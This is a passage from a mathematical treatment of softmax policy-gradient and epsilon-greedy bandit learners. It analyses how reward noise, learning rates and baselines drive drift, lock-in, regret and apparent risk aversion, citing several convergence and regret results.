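The drift in $p$ describes how $p$ changes on average, and other averages behave differently. For two actions with unit variance, Lattimore computes the average of $e^{z}$, the odds of the first action against the second. Noise adds a positive term proportional to $\eta^2$ to this average and to the average odds of the second action against the first. With equal means, both average odds rise, which is possible because each is the average of an exponential.

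For the learner at $p=0.1$ with $\eta=0.1$ and a risky action paying ±1, one round changes the averages as follows:

| Quantity | Average change |
|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0 |
| Probability of the risky action | +0.00012 |
| Odds of risky against safe | +0.00018 |
| Odds of safe against risky | +0.0146 |
| Logarithm of the risky action's probability | −0.00015 |
| Logarithm of the safe action's probability | −0.00015 |

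In that round, nine in ten learners do not try the risky action, and their probability of choosing it does not change. It rises for half of the rest and falls for the other half, so the median change is zero.

### Large steps and lopsided rewards

The Taylor expansion needs small steps. At $p=0.1$, with rewards of ±1 from the risky action, the exact average rise compares with the formula like this:

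| Learning rate | Exact rise per round | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000117 | 0.000117 |
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.0117 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.292 |

The exact rise levels off because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, a limit the formula does not include. After a huge step, the risky action's probability is nearly 1 or nearly 0, with an average just under one half, and the learner takes such a step in only a tenth of the rounds.

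The direction of this shift holds more generally than its size. If the risky action's rewards are symmetric around the baseline and the safe action's reward always equals the baseline, the average probability of choosing the risky action moves toward one half at any learning rate. When that probability starts below one half, this happens because a reward above the baseline moves the learner through steeper parts of the softmax curve than a reward equally far below it does, whatever the distance.

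This argument depends on the rewards being distributed symmetrically. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 otherwise, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. At $p=0.5$ the second-order drift is zero, but with $\eta=1$, choosing the risky action lowers its probability to 0.471 on average. This happens because the rare large reward moves the learner onto the flat top of the softmax curve, where further increases in preference barely change the probability. Reversing the signs of the rewards raises the average probability by the same amount. Two actions with equal means and variances can therefore fare differently if their rewards are skewed in different directions.

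Jia and Ouyang's proof of the diffusion approximation shows the same dependence. Lattimore believed, but did not prove, that such a continuous-time process describes the learner well. Jia and Ouyang consider a sequence of learners whose steps become smaller and more numerous while their reward noise grows, so that noise and signal stay comparable over a whole run. They show that the learners' random paths converge to that of the continuous process. The error in the average of any smooth bounded quantity shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds per unit of time, and as fast as one over that number if the noise has no skew. Their limit also removes the baseline from the drift, because the growing noise makes the fixed offset negligible. For a learner with modest noise and a poor baseline, this discards what can be the most important part of $c_R$ and $c_S$.

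### The natural gradient

One might suspect that the drift is an accident of using logits. The natural policy gradient offers a partial test. It rescales each update by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the policy responds to its parameters, so that the average first-order change in the policy does not depend on how a designer parameterises it. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derive the motion of a two-action learner under this rule. Writing $\alpha$ for its learning rate, the gap moves by $\alpha/p$ times the advantage after the risky action and by $-\alpha/(1-p)$ times the advantage after the safe one. The average change in the probability is

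$$\alpha p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}(1-2p)\left[(1-p)c_R + p\,c_S\right].$$

The second term has the same form as the ordinary learner's drift, without the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$. Fabbricatore and Palyulin compare the two terms to forces in Kimura's equation for an evolving population. They call the first "selection", because it favours the better action, and the second "mutation", because it pushes the learner away from policies that always choose one action. The modeller chooses the mutation rates in Kimura's equation, but here they arise from reward noise, the baseline and the learning rate.

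Rescaling therefore does not remove the effect, and it makes the effect much stronger when probabilities are near 0 or 1. With one noisy action of variance 1, the drift is $+0.36\alpha^2$ at $p=0.1$ and $-0.04\alpha^2$ at $p=0.9$. The ratio of their sizes is still nine to one, but both drifts are about 31 times as large as they are without rescaling at the same learning rate. At $\alpha=0.1$ and $p=0.1$, the noisy action's mean reward could be about 0.4 lower than the other action's before its average probability stopped rising.

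Fabbricatore and Palyulin compare their equation with simulated learners whose actions have mean rewards of +1 and −1. With a standard deviation of 9 for both actions, $\alpha=0.01$ and a baseline of zero, selection and mutation cancel when the better action has a probability of about 0.84. Above that point, the average step moves back toward the worse action. This balance describes average steps and doesn't predict where individual runs end.

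In their equation for $k$ actions, if every action has variance $\sigma^2$, the mutation term for action $a$ simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\sigma^2(1-k\pi_a)$, which pulls every probability toward $1/k$. Unequal variances move this balance point. For three actions with equal means but variances of 4, 1 and 1, the mutation terms are all zero at probabilities of about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, so the noisiest action has the highest probability. When all actions are equally likely, the natural and ordinary policy-gradient formulas agree exactly if $\alpha=\eta/k$.

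The expansion fails sooner for the natural gradient because its steps grow as an action becomes rare. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $p=0.001$, a reward of ±1 from the risky action moves the gap by 100. The formula predicts that the action's probability rises by an average of 0.005 per round. The true average rise is about 0.0005, because the learner chooses the action once in a thousand rounds and the action's average probability after being chosen cannot exceed one half. Fabbricatore and Palyulin interpret the mutation term as a sign that large learning rates keep a policy away from the edges, but their expansion overstates this push when the policy is very close to an edge.

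### The drift in a social dilemma

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, apply ordinary REINFORCE to a population of learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting always gives a player $c$ more than cooperating, and a cooperating partner adds $b$ to the player's payoff whatever the player does. Here $b$ and $c$ are the game's payoffs, not the baseline or the mean squared advantages above. They model each update as a random step with a given mean and variance and derive how the probability of cooperating changes. For a single round with equal mean rewards, their noise term is exactly the second-order drift derived above. With unequal means it differs slightly, because they use the variance of the step where the Taylor expansion calls for its mean square.

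The partner's choice is a common shock, and in a single round the drift it causes pulls every player toward cooperating half the time. Russell and colleagues set the benefit to $b=3$ and the cost to $c=0.1$, and use no baseline. Suppose a player cooperates 10 per cent of the time and its partners cooperate half the time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the drift could offset a cost of only about 0.036, so the player's average cooperation falls. At 0.03, it could offset about 0.109, which exceeds the actual cost of 0.1, and average cooperation would rise for a while even though defecting always earns a higher reward.

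The simulations test a richer model, in which 1,000 learners play two rounds per episode for 5 million episodes and keep or change partners according to one of four rules. For every rule, the predicted distribution of strategies closely matches the average of 30 simulations. When partners always stay together or always separate, defection comes to dominate. When only cooperating pairs or only defecting pairs stay together, clusters of cooperators and defectors form.

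The match supports the diffusion approximation as a whole, but it does not isolate the second-order drift. Russell and colleagues also start a population with every player at exactly 0.5, where the drift is zero, and find that a higher learning rate can still produce a group of cooperators. They attribute this to noise spreading out the players' strategies. Under the rules that favour staying with similar partners, the average benefit of cooperating over two rounds is $b$ times the variance of strategies in the population, minus $2c$, so cooperation becomes beneficial once the variance is large enough. This involves a change in the mean rewards, which cannot happen in a bandit with fixed rewards. They also report that their approximation becomes less accurate at higher learning rates, where noise helps cooperation most.

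### Using noise to leave a concentrated policy

A learner that has settled on a bad action can stay with it for a very long time, because ordinary REINFORCE barely moves the logits when the policy takes its usual action. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* proposes changing only the logit of the chosen action, by $\eta(r-b)$. When the baseline equals the policy's mean reward, the average step is the same as before, but its noise is different. If the policy always picks one action, the ordinary update has zero variance, while the alternate update has the full variance of that action's reward. That action's logit then takes a random walk until the learner begins to try other actions.

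The experiments use three actions with mean rewards of 0, 0 and 1. In the hard case, the learner starts with a logit of 10 on a bad action and 0 on the others, so it picks the bad action about 99.99 per cent of the time. With reward noise of standard deviation 1, learners using the alternate update found good policies within 1,000 steps, but learners using the ordinary update or the exact average gradient did not. Without the noise, no method found a good policy. When all actions started with equal probabilities, the methods did about equally well without noise. The hard-case results with and without noise are good evidence that the noise helps the alternate update move away from the bad action.

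The size of the random walk makes the result plausible. With $\eta=0.5$, the favoured logit typically moves 10 away from its starting value in about 400 rounds. Under the ordinary update, each step from the same starting value is about 10,000 times smaller.

The alternate update also changes which noise matters. For two actions with equal means and an exact baseline, its second-order drift is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}p(1-p)(1-2p)\left[p\,\sigma_R^2 + (1-p)\sigma_S^2\right].$$

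Each variance is now weighted by its own action's probability instead of the other action's. With noise only in the risky action and $\sigma_R=1$, the drift is $+0.0036\eta^2$ at $p=0.1$ and $-0.0324\eta^2$ at $p=0.9$. The nine-to-one ratio is the same as before, but the larger drift is now at $p=0.9$. A group of learners split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore lose average probability on the risky action, though the average logit step is the same as under ordinary REINFORCE. Two unbiased estimators of the same gradient can thus shift average probability in opposite directions.

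Whether the random walk harms a good policy depends on the learning rate and on how much better the noisy action is. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* argues that it does no harm, because the reward signal corrects the learner as soon as it moves away from the good policy. At $p=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$, the noisy action has to be better by about 0.2 for its probability to stay the same on average. If it is better by 1, its probability falls on average only when it is above about 0.98, so the harm is mild. The harm is more serious with a larger learning rate or a smaller advantage.

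Averaging the gradient over a batch of samples weakens the escape because it reduces the variance that drives the walk. Noise also seems to help in sequential tasks. Garg (2021) reports in *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that, on a five-state chain with concentrated starting policies, the alternate update did worse without reward noise.

Bias in the baseline is a second mechanism that helps these learners escape. If the baseline is too high, the alternate update penalizes the actions the learner chooses most often, which spreads out its choices. For mean rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a fixed baseline of 4, the average step is zero at probabilities of 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. A baseline of −4 has the opposite effect, and in the experiments it made the alternate update perform worse than the ordinary one even from equal starting probabilities.

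*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* attributes its results on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Acrobot, to this bias, not to reward noise. Halfway through training, the experimenters swapped the effects of the left and right actions. Rewards fell, the learned baseline was suddenly too high, and the policy became more random just when it needed to explore. The alternate update recovered better on MountainCar and had a smaller advantage on Acrobot.

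## Long-run choice, lock-in and the learning rate

The second-order drift describes the average change over a single round. A learner's preferences after many rounds also depend on how often it still tries each action and how far each try moves the logits. As an action becomes less likely, the learner tries it less often and can reach lock-in, a state in which one action is so likely that further learning is very slow.

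### The diffusion approximation

The diffusion approximation replaces the learner's separate jumps with a continuous random path that has the same average step and the same step variance. For two actions, the logit gap follows

$$dz = 2\eta p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S)\,dt + 2\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)\left[(1-p)\sigma_R^2+p\,\sigma_S^2\right]}\;dB,$$

where $t$ counts rounds and $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term is the trend and the second is the noise.

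Suppose only the risky action is noisy, with rewards of ±1, and let $p=0.001$ and $\eta=0.1$. The real learner's gap stays the same for about 1,000 rounds, then changes by 0.2 when it tries the risky action. The continuous path moves by about 0.006 every round. After 10,000 rounds both have typically moved about 0.6, so the difference hardly matters. At $\eta=5$, a single try would move the real gap by about 10, a jump that a continuous path cannot reproduce.

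Lattimore suggests that the approximation may also be good at larger rates late in learning, because the noise shrinks in both processes. The approximation leaves out the size of individual jumps and any skew in the rewards, and Jia and Ouyang's limit also leaves out the baseline. A version that matches the real variance of the updates keeps the baseline and replaces $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ with $c_R$ and $c_S$.

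### When one action is best

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that REINFORCE without a baseline converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same mean reward. Earlier proofs required small or shrinking learning rates, because a large step can, on average, lower the expected reward.

The proof first shows that the learner cannot pick one action forever. Suppose there are two actions and the learner keeps choosing one whose reward is always 1. Each choice widens the gap by $2\eta$ times the other action's probability, so that probability falls only about as fast as $1/(2\eta t)$. The sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so the learner is certain to try the other action eventually.

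With two actions, the better one wins because the trend in the gap eventually outgrows the noise. Let $S$ be the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all rounds so far. The accumulated trend is $2\eta S$ times the difference in means, while the accumulated noise has a variance at most proportional to $S$, and so a typical size at most proportional to $\sqrt{S}$. $S$ grows without bound, because if it levelled off, the gap would settle at a finite value, where $p(1-p)$ is not zero and $S$ would keep growing. Jia and Ouyang prove the same result for the diffusion with any number of actions, again assuming that all the means differ.

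The guarantee does not limit how long the learner may take. For a learner that has settled on an action with reward 1, the expected number of tries of the other action between rounds $n$ and $10n$ is $\ln(10)/(2\eta)$, which is about 12 at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.12 at $\eta=10$. At the larger rate, a run would have to be nearly 500 million times as long to add one expected try.

Noise may not move the learner away from an action it strongly prefers either, because updates tend to shrink as that preference grows. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that the mean squared length of an update is at most four times the squared maximum reward, multiplied by the probability of choosing any action other than the most likely one. When the most likely action has a probability of 0.999, this limit is only 0.004 times the squared maximum reward.

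These proofs also give each action its own logit. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study policies whose logits are weighted sums of a few features, so an update for one action also changes the logits of the others. In two of their examples, four actions have mean rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features each. With one set of features, exact gradients lead to the best action from any start. With the other, the learner never reaches the best action from some starts and can get stuck on the action worth 8. Only the first set allows a weighted sum that ranks the actions in the same order as their mean rewards. Under similar conditions on the features, they prove that the learner also converges at any constant learning rate when rewards are noisy, but they too assume that no two actions have the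 same mean reward.

### Regret and the learning rate

Regret measures what the learner loses along the way. It is the total mean reward of always choosing the best action minus the total mean reward of the actions the learner chose:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{A_t}.$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $A_t$ is the action in round $t$. A learner that picks an action with mean $\mu^* - 0.1$ in 300 rounds adds 30 to its regret, whatever rewards it receives.

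Good bandit algorithms have logarithmic regret, meaning that multiplying the number of rounds by ten adds only a fixed amount of regret. Convergence does not guarantee this, because a few runs that stay on the wrong action for a very long time can dominate the average regret, even if they all eventually recover.

For the diffusion, Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic regret if one action is uniquely best and

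$$\eta < \frac{2\Delta_j}{k\,\max(\sigma_1^2,\sigma_j^2)} \quad\text{for every worse action } j.$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions, $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the best action's reward, and $\Delta_j$ is how far action $j$'s mean reward falls below the best action's. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 between their mean rewards and a largest standard deviation of 1, the learning rate must be below 0.1. If the largest standard deviation is 2, the limit falls to 0.025.

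With more actions, the limit depends on which one is noisy. If the second of three actions is worse than the best by 0.1 and the third by 1, and all have a standard deviation of 1, the limit is about 0.067. Raising only the third action's standard deviation to 3 does not change the limit, because that action's large gap compensates for its noise. Raising only the best action's standard deviation to 3 lowers the limit to 0.0074, because the best action appears in every comparison.

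For two actions starting at equal probabilities, with a gap of 0.1 and a largest standard deviation of 1, their theorem gives these upper bounds on average regret:

| Learning rate | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 239 | 682 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 181 |
| 0.09 | 102 | 153 |

Choosing at random would lose 500 and 50,000. A very small learning rate is safe but slow, while the bound goes to infinity as the rate approaches 0.1.

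Jia and Ouyang's proof for the actual algorithm, which updates in discrete steps, needs a stricter condition than the diffusion approximation does. If the rewards and the baseline lie between 0 and 1, a learning rate of at most the smallest gap divided by $2k$ is enough, where $k$ is the number of actions. For two actions with a gap of 0.1, that limit is 0.025. Rewards in this range have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the diffusion condition would allow any rate below 0.4 in the same example. Both conditions are sufficient, but larger rates may also work.

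Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) give evidence of failure in *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* For two actions, they find a sharp learning-rate threshold that scales with the gap between the actions' mean rewards. Regret is logarithmic on every problem when the learning rate is below this threshold, but can grow as a power of the number of rounds on some problems when it is above.

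### Why noisy good actions get stuck

The diffusion approximation explains this threshold, through a rough calculation that is not taken from the published proofs. Let $\Delta$ be the gap and $p$ the probability of the better action, and suppose that bad luck has made that action rare. The trend toward it is then about $2\eta\Delta p$ per round, and the variance is about $4\eta^2\sigma_1^2p$. Both are proportional to $p$, so the action's rarity slows the learner down but doesn't change the ratio of trend to variance.

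A Brownian motion with this balance falls from 0 to $-L$ with probability $e^{-\Delta L/(\eta\sigma_1^2)}$. To be stuck still after $n$ rounds, a run must have fallen to about $-\ln(4\eta^2\sigma_1^2n)$. The share of stuck runs is therefore proportional to $n^{-\Delta/(\eta\sigma_1^2)}$, and each loses $\Delta$ per round. Their contribution to average regret grows like $n^{1-\Delta/(\eta\sigma_1^2)}$, which keeps growing whenever $\eta$ is above $\Delta/\sigma_1^2$. For a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimates are:

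| Learning rate | Runs stuck after 1,000,000 rounds | Growth of their regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 in 100 million | none |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 400 | $n^{0.5}$ |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 16 | $n^{0.8}$ |

Only the better action's noise appears in this calculation. If the baseline is accurate and only the worse action is noisy, the variance shrinks like $p^2$ while the trend shrinks like $p$, so the trend dominates again before the better action becomes very rare. At $\eta=0.2$, about 14 consecutive draws of the better action, each with a reward 1 below the baseline, lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.01. It would take about 250 consecutive draws of the worse action, each with a reward 1 above the baseline, to have the same effect.

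A learner is therefore much more likely to abandon a good action because it is risky than to settle on a bad one because it is risky. The calculation also suggests that Jia and Ouyang's condition, which uses the larger of the two variances, is stricter than necessary when only the worse action has noisy rewards.

### Picking a winner

With more than two actions, the learner can fail well before either good action becomes rare. In Lattimore's construction, two good actions have noisy rewards and differ in mean by a small amount $\Delta_2$. Every other action is worse by 1 and has a noiseless reward.

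The expected change in an action's logit is the learning rate $\eta$ times the action's probability times its advantage over the policy's mean reward. Suppose the two good actions pay 1 on average and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, while the bad actions pay 0. The mean reward is then 0.5, so the two good logits rise by $0.15\eta$ and $0.10\eta$ on average, and the more probable action pulls further ahead. If the less probable one paid 0.002 more, its logit would still rise by only about $0.1003\eta$.

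Early noise determines which action is ahead, and the learner then amplifies the difference. Lattimore uses a clock $s$ to measure the learner's progress against the bad actions. While the difference between the good logits is small, noise contributes about $\sqrt{\eta}\,e^{s/2}$ to it and the true difference in means contributes about $2\Delta_2e^{s/2}$. Both grow at the same rate, so the outcome depends on their initial sizes. If $\sqrt{\eta}$ is well above $\Delta_2$, the winner is close to random. Once the bad actions are negligible, the learner is left with a two-action problem, and its starting point may be very bad.

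The theorem applies when the learning rate $\eta$ is at least a constant times $\Delta_2^2$ and at most a constant divided by $k$. Regret then grows linearly with the number of rounds, up to a horizon that can be exponentially long in the number of actions. Simulations of the real algorithm with $\Delta_2=0.002$ reproduce the effect. The same experiment with three actions suggests that the effect requires more bad actions, as Lattimore expected.

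This is consistent with Jia and Ouyang, whose condition allows learning rates proportional to $\Delta_2$ rather than its square, because the fixed part of their regret bound can grow exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions, every worse action's mean reward 0.1 below the best, standard deviations of 1 and $\eta=0.01$, the fixed part alone is about 11 million. Choosing at random would take more than 100 million rounds to lose as much. Regret that is eventually logarithmic can therefore look linear throughout any realistic training run.

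Lattimore also proves a guarantee without this exponential term, but it requires a much smaller learning rate, at most $\Delta_2^2/(8\ln(2n^2))$. This limit is about 0.00004 for a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds.

### When the means are equal

The convergence theorems assume that no two actions have the same mean reward. *Small steps no more* leaves ties as an open question, but conjectures that the algorithm still works. When there are only two actions and they tie, every policy earns the same mean reward, so the remaining question is which action the learner ends up choosing. The answer below is a calculation under the diffusion approximation, not a published theorem.

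Take the safe-or-risky problem with a noiseless safe action and a baseline exactly equal to the common mean. The trend disappears, and the gap is a Brownian motion that runs at an uneven speed. Its variance per round is

$$v = 4\eta^2\sigma_R^2\,p(1-p)^2.$$

The gap moves most slowly when the risky action dominates. When the safe action dominates, $p$ is about $e^{z}$ and the variance shrinks like $e^{-|z|}$. The learner seldom tries the risky action, but each try moves the gap by a full step. When the risky action dominates, $1-p$ is about $e^{-z}$ and the variance shrinks like $e^{-2z}$. The learner tries the risky action almost every round, but each try moves the gap only slightly. Choosing the safe action would move the gap by a large step if its reward differed from the baseline, but the two are always equal, so the gap doesn't change.

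The number of rounds needed to move one unit is roughly the inverse of the variance, which is about $e^{x}/(4\eta^2\sigma_R^2)$ at a gap of $-x$ and about $e^{2x}/(4\eta^2\sigma_R^2)$ at $+x$. These times grow so quickly with $x$ that a run spends nearly all its rounds close to the point it has reached where moving takes longest. After $n$ rounds, the gap is near $-L$ or $+L/2$, where $L=\ln(4\eta^2\sigma_R^2n)$, depending on which of the two the Brownian motion reached first.

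The speed at which a Brownian motion runs does not affect which point it reaches first. Starting from 0, it reaches $+L/2$ before $-L$ with probability

$$\frac{L}{L+L/2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The risky action therefore eventually dominates in two thirds of runs. The average gap is still zero, because the gap is near $L/2$ in those runs and near $-L$ in the rest. With $\eta=0.1$, $\sigma_R=1$ and a million rounds, $L$ is about 10.6, so the risky action's probability is near 0.995 in two thirds of runs and near 1 in 40,000 in the other third.

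The learning rate affects only how many rounds the learner takes to reach a given stage. Dividing the rate by ten multiplies that number by 100. The starting policy matters for a long time because its influence fades only in proportion to $1/L$. If the risky action starts at a probability of 0.1, its chance of dominating after a million rounds is still only about 53 per cent.

The two-thirds result depends on the safe action never changing the gap. If both actions are noisy, or if the baseline is off by a fixed amount, choosing the safe action when it is rare produces a large step. The variance then shrinks at the same exponential rate on both sides, the two distances become nearly equal, and the chance tends to one half.

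| Situation | Variance when risky dominates | Variance when safe dominates | Long-run chance that risky dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only risky is noisy, exact baseline | proportional to $(1-p)^2$ | proportional to $p$ | 2/3 |
| Both are noisy | proportional to $1-p$ | proportional to $p$ | 1/2 |
| Only risky is noisy, baseline off | proportional to $1-p$ | proportional to $p$ | 1/2 |

The approach to one half can be extremely slow. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the safe action and 1 for the risky action, and $\eta=0.1$, the safe action's noise starts to matter only after about 250,000 rounds. The risky action's chance is still about 64 per cent after a million rounds and 55 per cent after a trillion. A real experiment would probably end long before reaching the limit.

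If the learner estimates its baseline as the average of all past rewards, the estimate becomes accurate fast enough to preserve the two-thirds result. But a moving average that always gives the latest reward the same weight keeps fluctuating, which has the same long-run effect as noise in the safe action.

When the means are equal, no run settles permanently, and this does not depend on the diffusion approximation. The real gap has no trend and, with bounded rewards, its steps are bounded. Such a process either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions, and it cannot converge here because the noise is never zero at a finite gap. The swings become very rare, however. With unit noise in the risky action only, an exact baseline and $\eta=0.1$, about one in six of the runs that the risky action dominated after 25,000 rounds had switched to the safe action by 25 million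 rounds. About a third of the runs that the safe action dominated had switched to the risky one over the same period.

### Low baselines and committal updates

A baseline that is too low makes most advantages positive, so the learner raises the probability of almost any action it tries. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour. A baseline that is too high has the opposite effect, as it did with the alternate update.

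The variance of the gradient estimate cannot explain the difference. That variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one produce equally noisy gradients. Chung and colleagues compare such pairs using a natural policy gradient learner on three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the best action starts as the least likely. Some runs end on the action worth 0.7 when the baseline is 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, but all 15 runs reach the best action when it is 0.5 above. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also end on the wrong action.

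In a second test, one action always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the baseline is −1. At three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs had settled on the worse action after 200 steps. With the natural gradient, this lock-in can be permanent because the steps do not shrink as the policy concentrates. The better action's probability then falls exponentially, so the expected number of times it will be tried again is finite. Chung and colleagues also prove that ordinary REINFORCE converges to the better action in this example, but they find that it can stay near the worse one for a long time.

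*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's mean reward lets the natural gradient converge to the best action, if the learning rate is suitably controlled. The variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance, the usual explanation, cannot be the reason. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. The proof assumes the learner uses the true mean rewards to set its baseline and learning rate, but a real learner would have to estimate them.

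Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal is in the furthest room. Learners with the lowest baseline got stuck on policies that reached no goal, while those with high baselines earned more but never fully settled on the best route. Another remedy is to collect data with a separate policy that keeps trying every action, such as an ε-greedy policy, which sometimes chooses at random. If the learner corrects for the difference between the two policies, this guarantees convergence for any bounded baseline.

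In the safe-or-risky problem, a low baseline can also determine which action the learner commits to first. Suppose both actions start with probability 0.5, $\eta=5$ and the baseline is −1. The safe action's reward of 0 gives an advantage of 1 and moves the gap to −5. The risky action's reward of +1 gives an advantage of 2 and moves the gap to +10, but its reward of −1 gives an advantage of 0 and changes nothing. The first change in the gap therefore favours the safe action in two thirds of runs. After that, each choice of the favoured action raises its probability or leaves it unchanged.

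### One bad draw

Large steps can make a learner almost stop trying a risky action, even with an exact baseline. Suppose $\eta$ is still 5 but the baseline is 0. If the first risky reward is −1, the risky action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0067, and the learner takes about 150 rounds on average to try it again. A second bad draw moves the gap to about −15, and the average wait rises to about 3 million rounds. A good second draw would instead raise the probability to 0.993.

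Once the unlucky runs have made their second try, a quarter of all runs have almost stopped choosing the risky action in this way. The others have had one good draw that put the risky action far ahead. They keep choosing it, but its later rewards barely change the logits at first, so a bad draw now has little effect. At $\eta=0.1$, the same learner would need about 28 consecutive bad draws to lower the risky action's probability from 0.5 to 0.01.

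If the risky action is slightly better on average, a learner that has pushed its probability close to zero loses reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* identifies the same difficulty for the natural gradient, where a bad sampled reward for a good action lowers the policy's expected reward. When the learner observes exact mean rewards and subtracts the policy's mean reward, no update lowers the expected reward at any constant learning rate. With noisy rewards, the proof requires a learning rate that is smaller when the sampled action is less probable, so that a single draw of a rare action cannot move the policy too far.

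## Why other learning rules avoid noisy actions

A softmax policy-gradient learner almost stops trying a risky action only if it takes large steps or has a long run of bad luck. Learners that estimate each action's value and usually pick the highest estimate routinely come close to abandoning the risky action, even when it is no worse than the safe one.

### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest rule of this kind is epsilon-greedy. It records each action's average reward so far. In round $t$, with probability $1-\varepsilon_t$, it picks the action with the highest average. Otherwise it explores by picking an action at random.

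*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) proves that this rule can be extremely risk-averse. Suppose one action always gives the same reward, no other action has a higher mean, and the other actions' rewards are continuous and symmetric around their means. If the exploration rate falls to zero slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, the probability that the learner picks the noiseless action tends to one. An earlier version, *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022), states that the result also holds for rewards of ±1, so it covers the safe-or-risky problem.

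In that problem the safe action's average is always 0, so the learner prefers the risky action when its risky rewards so far add up to more than zero, and the safe action when they add up to less. With an exploration rate of 0.1, it tries the risky action in 95 per cent of rounds while the total is positive and in 5 per cent while it is negative. An unlucky start takes about as many risky tries to wear off as an equally lucky one, but the unlucky learner makes those tries 19 times more slowly, so at any given moment more learners have a low estimate than a high one.

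Haupt and Narayanan derive a limit result from this by considering the last time the total crossed zero. If the total is positive now, it has stayed positive since then despite a new draw in nearly every round. A symmetric random walk stays positive for $n$ steps with probability of about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$. The time since the last crossing grows without limit, so this probability falls to zero. A negative total can last just as many rounds with hardly any draws. A softmax learner's policy also changes at an uneven speed, but with an exact baseline it changes most slowly when the risky action has most of the probability.

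If the exploration rate stays fixed at $\varepsilon$, a positive total after $n$ rounds is typically about $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon/2)n}$ in size, and a negative one about $\sqrt{(\varepsilon/2)n}$. Every risky reward averages zero, so the average total over all runs is also zero. Positive totals are larger, so they must be rarer, and the ratio of positive to negative runs is $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ to $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total is positive in about 19 per cent of runs, and the learner picks the risky action about 22 per cent of the time, including when it explores.

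### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan's first proposed correction divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this multiplies a risky reward by about 4.5 when the learner was avoiding the action and by 1.03 when it was favouring it. The larger weight exactly offsets how rarely the learner chooses an action it is avoiding, so the weighted total has the same variance per round whether it is above or below zero, and it is positive half the time.

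Dividing by the full probability would make the estimate of each action's mean unbiased, which sounds like the more principled choice. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulation, however, it made the learner risk-seeking. The calculation above explains why, since the weighted total now moves faster when it is negative. The long-run share of rounds in which the learner picks the risky action is then the mirror image of the original:

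| Exploration rate | Plain average | Divided by square root | Divided by full probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

An unbiased estimate therefore does not guarantee risk-neutral choices. The learner chooses based on which estimate is higher, and an estimate can be correct on average but too low most of the time.

The proof for the square-root correction covers two actions with mean zero, one of them noiseless, and exploration that fades more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. If exploration fades like $1/t$, a single exploratory reward in round $t$ gets a weight of about $\sqrt{2t}$, which is as large as the whole weighted total typically is. One draw can then reverse the learner's choice, so the averaging argument fails. In simulations with this faster fading, the learner again favoured the safe action. It also did so when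 Haupt and Narayanan added a third action that always gave −1.

The second correction, optimism, works for any number of equally good actions. It adds a bonus to the average reward of action $a$,

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a(t)}},$$

where $N_a(t)$ is the number of times the learner has tried the action and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\rho=2$, an action that the learner has tried 10 times in 1,000 rounds gets a bonus of about 1.66, and one that it has tried 990 times gets about 0.17. A low estimate therefore cannot keep an action out for long. For a large enough $\rho$, the learner ends up choosing equally good actions equally often. The simulations agree for $\rho=2$, but with $\rho=0.02$ the bonus was too small and the learner still avoided noise.

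### How far the result extends

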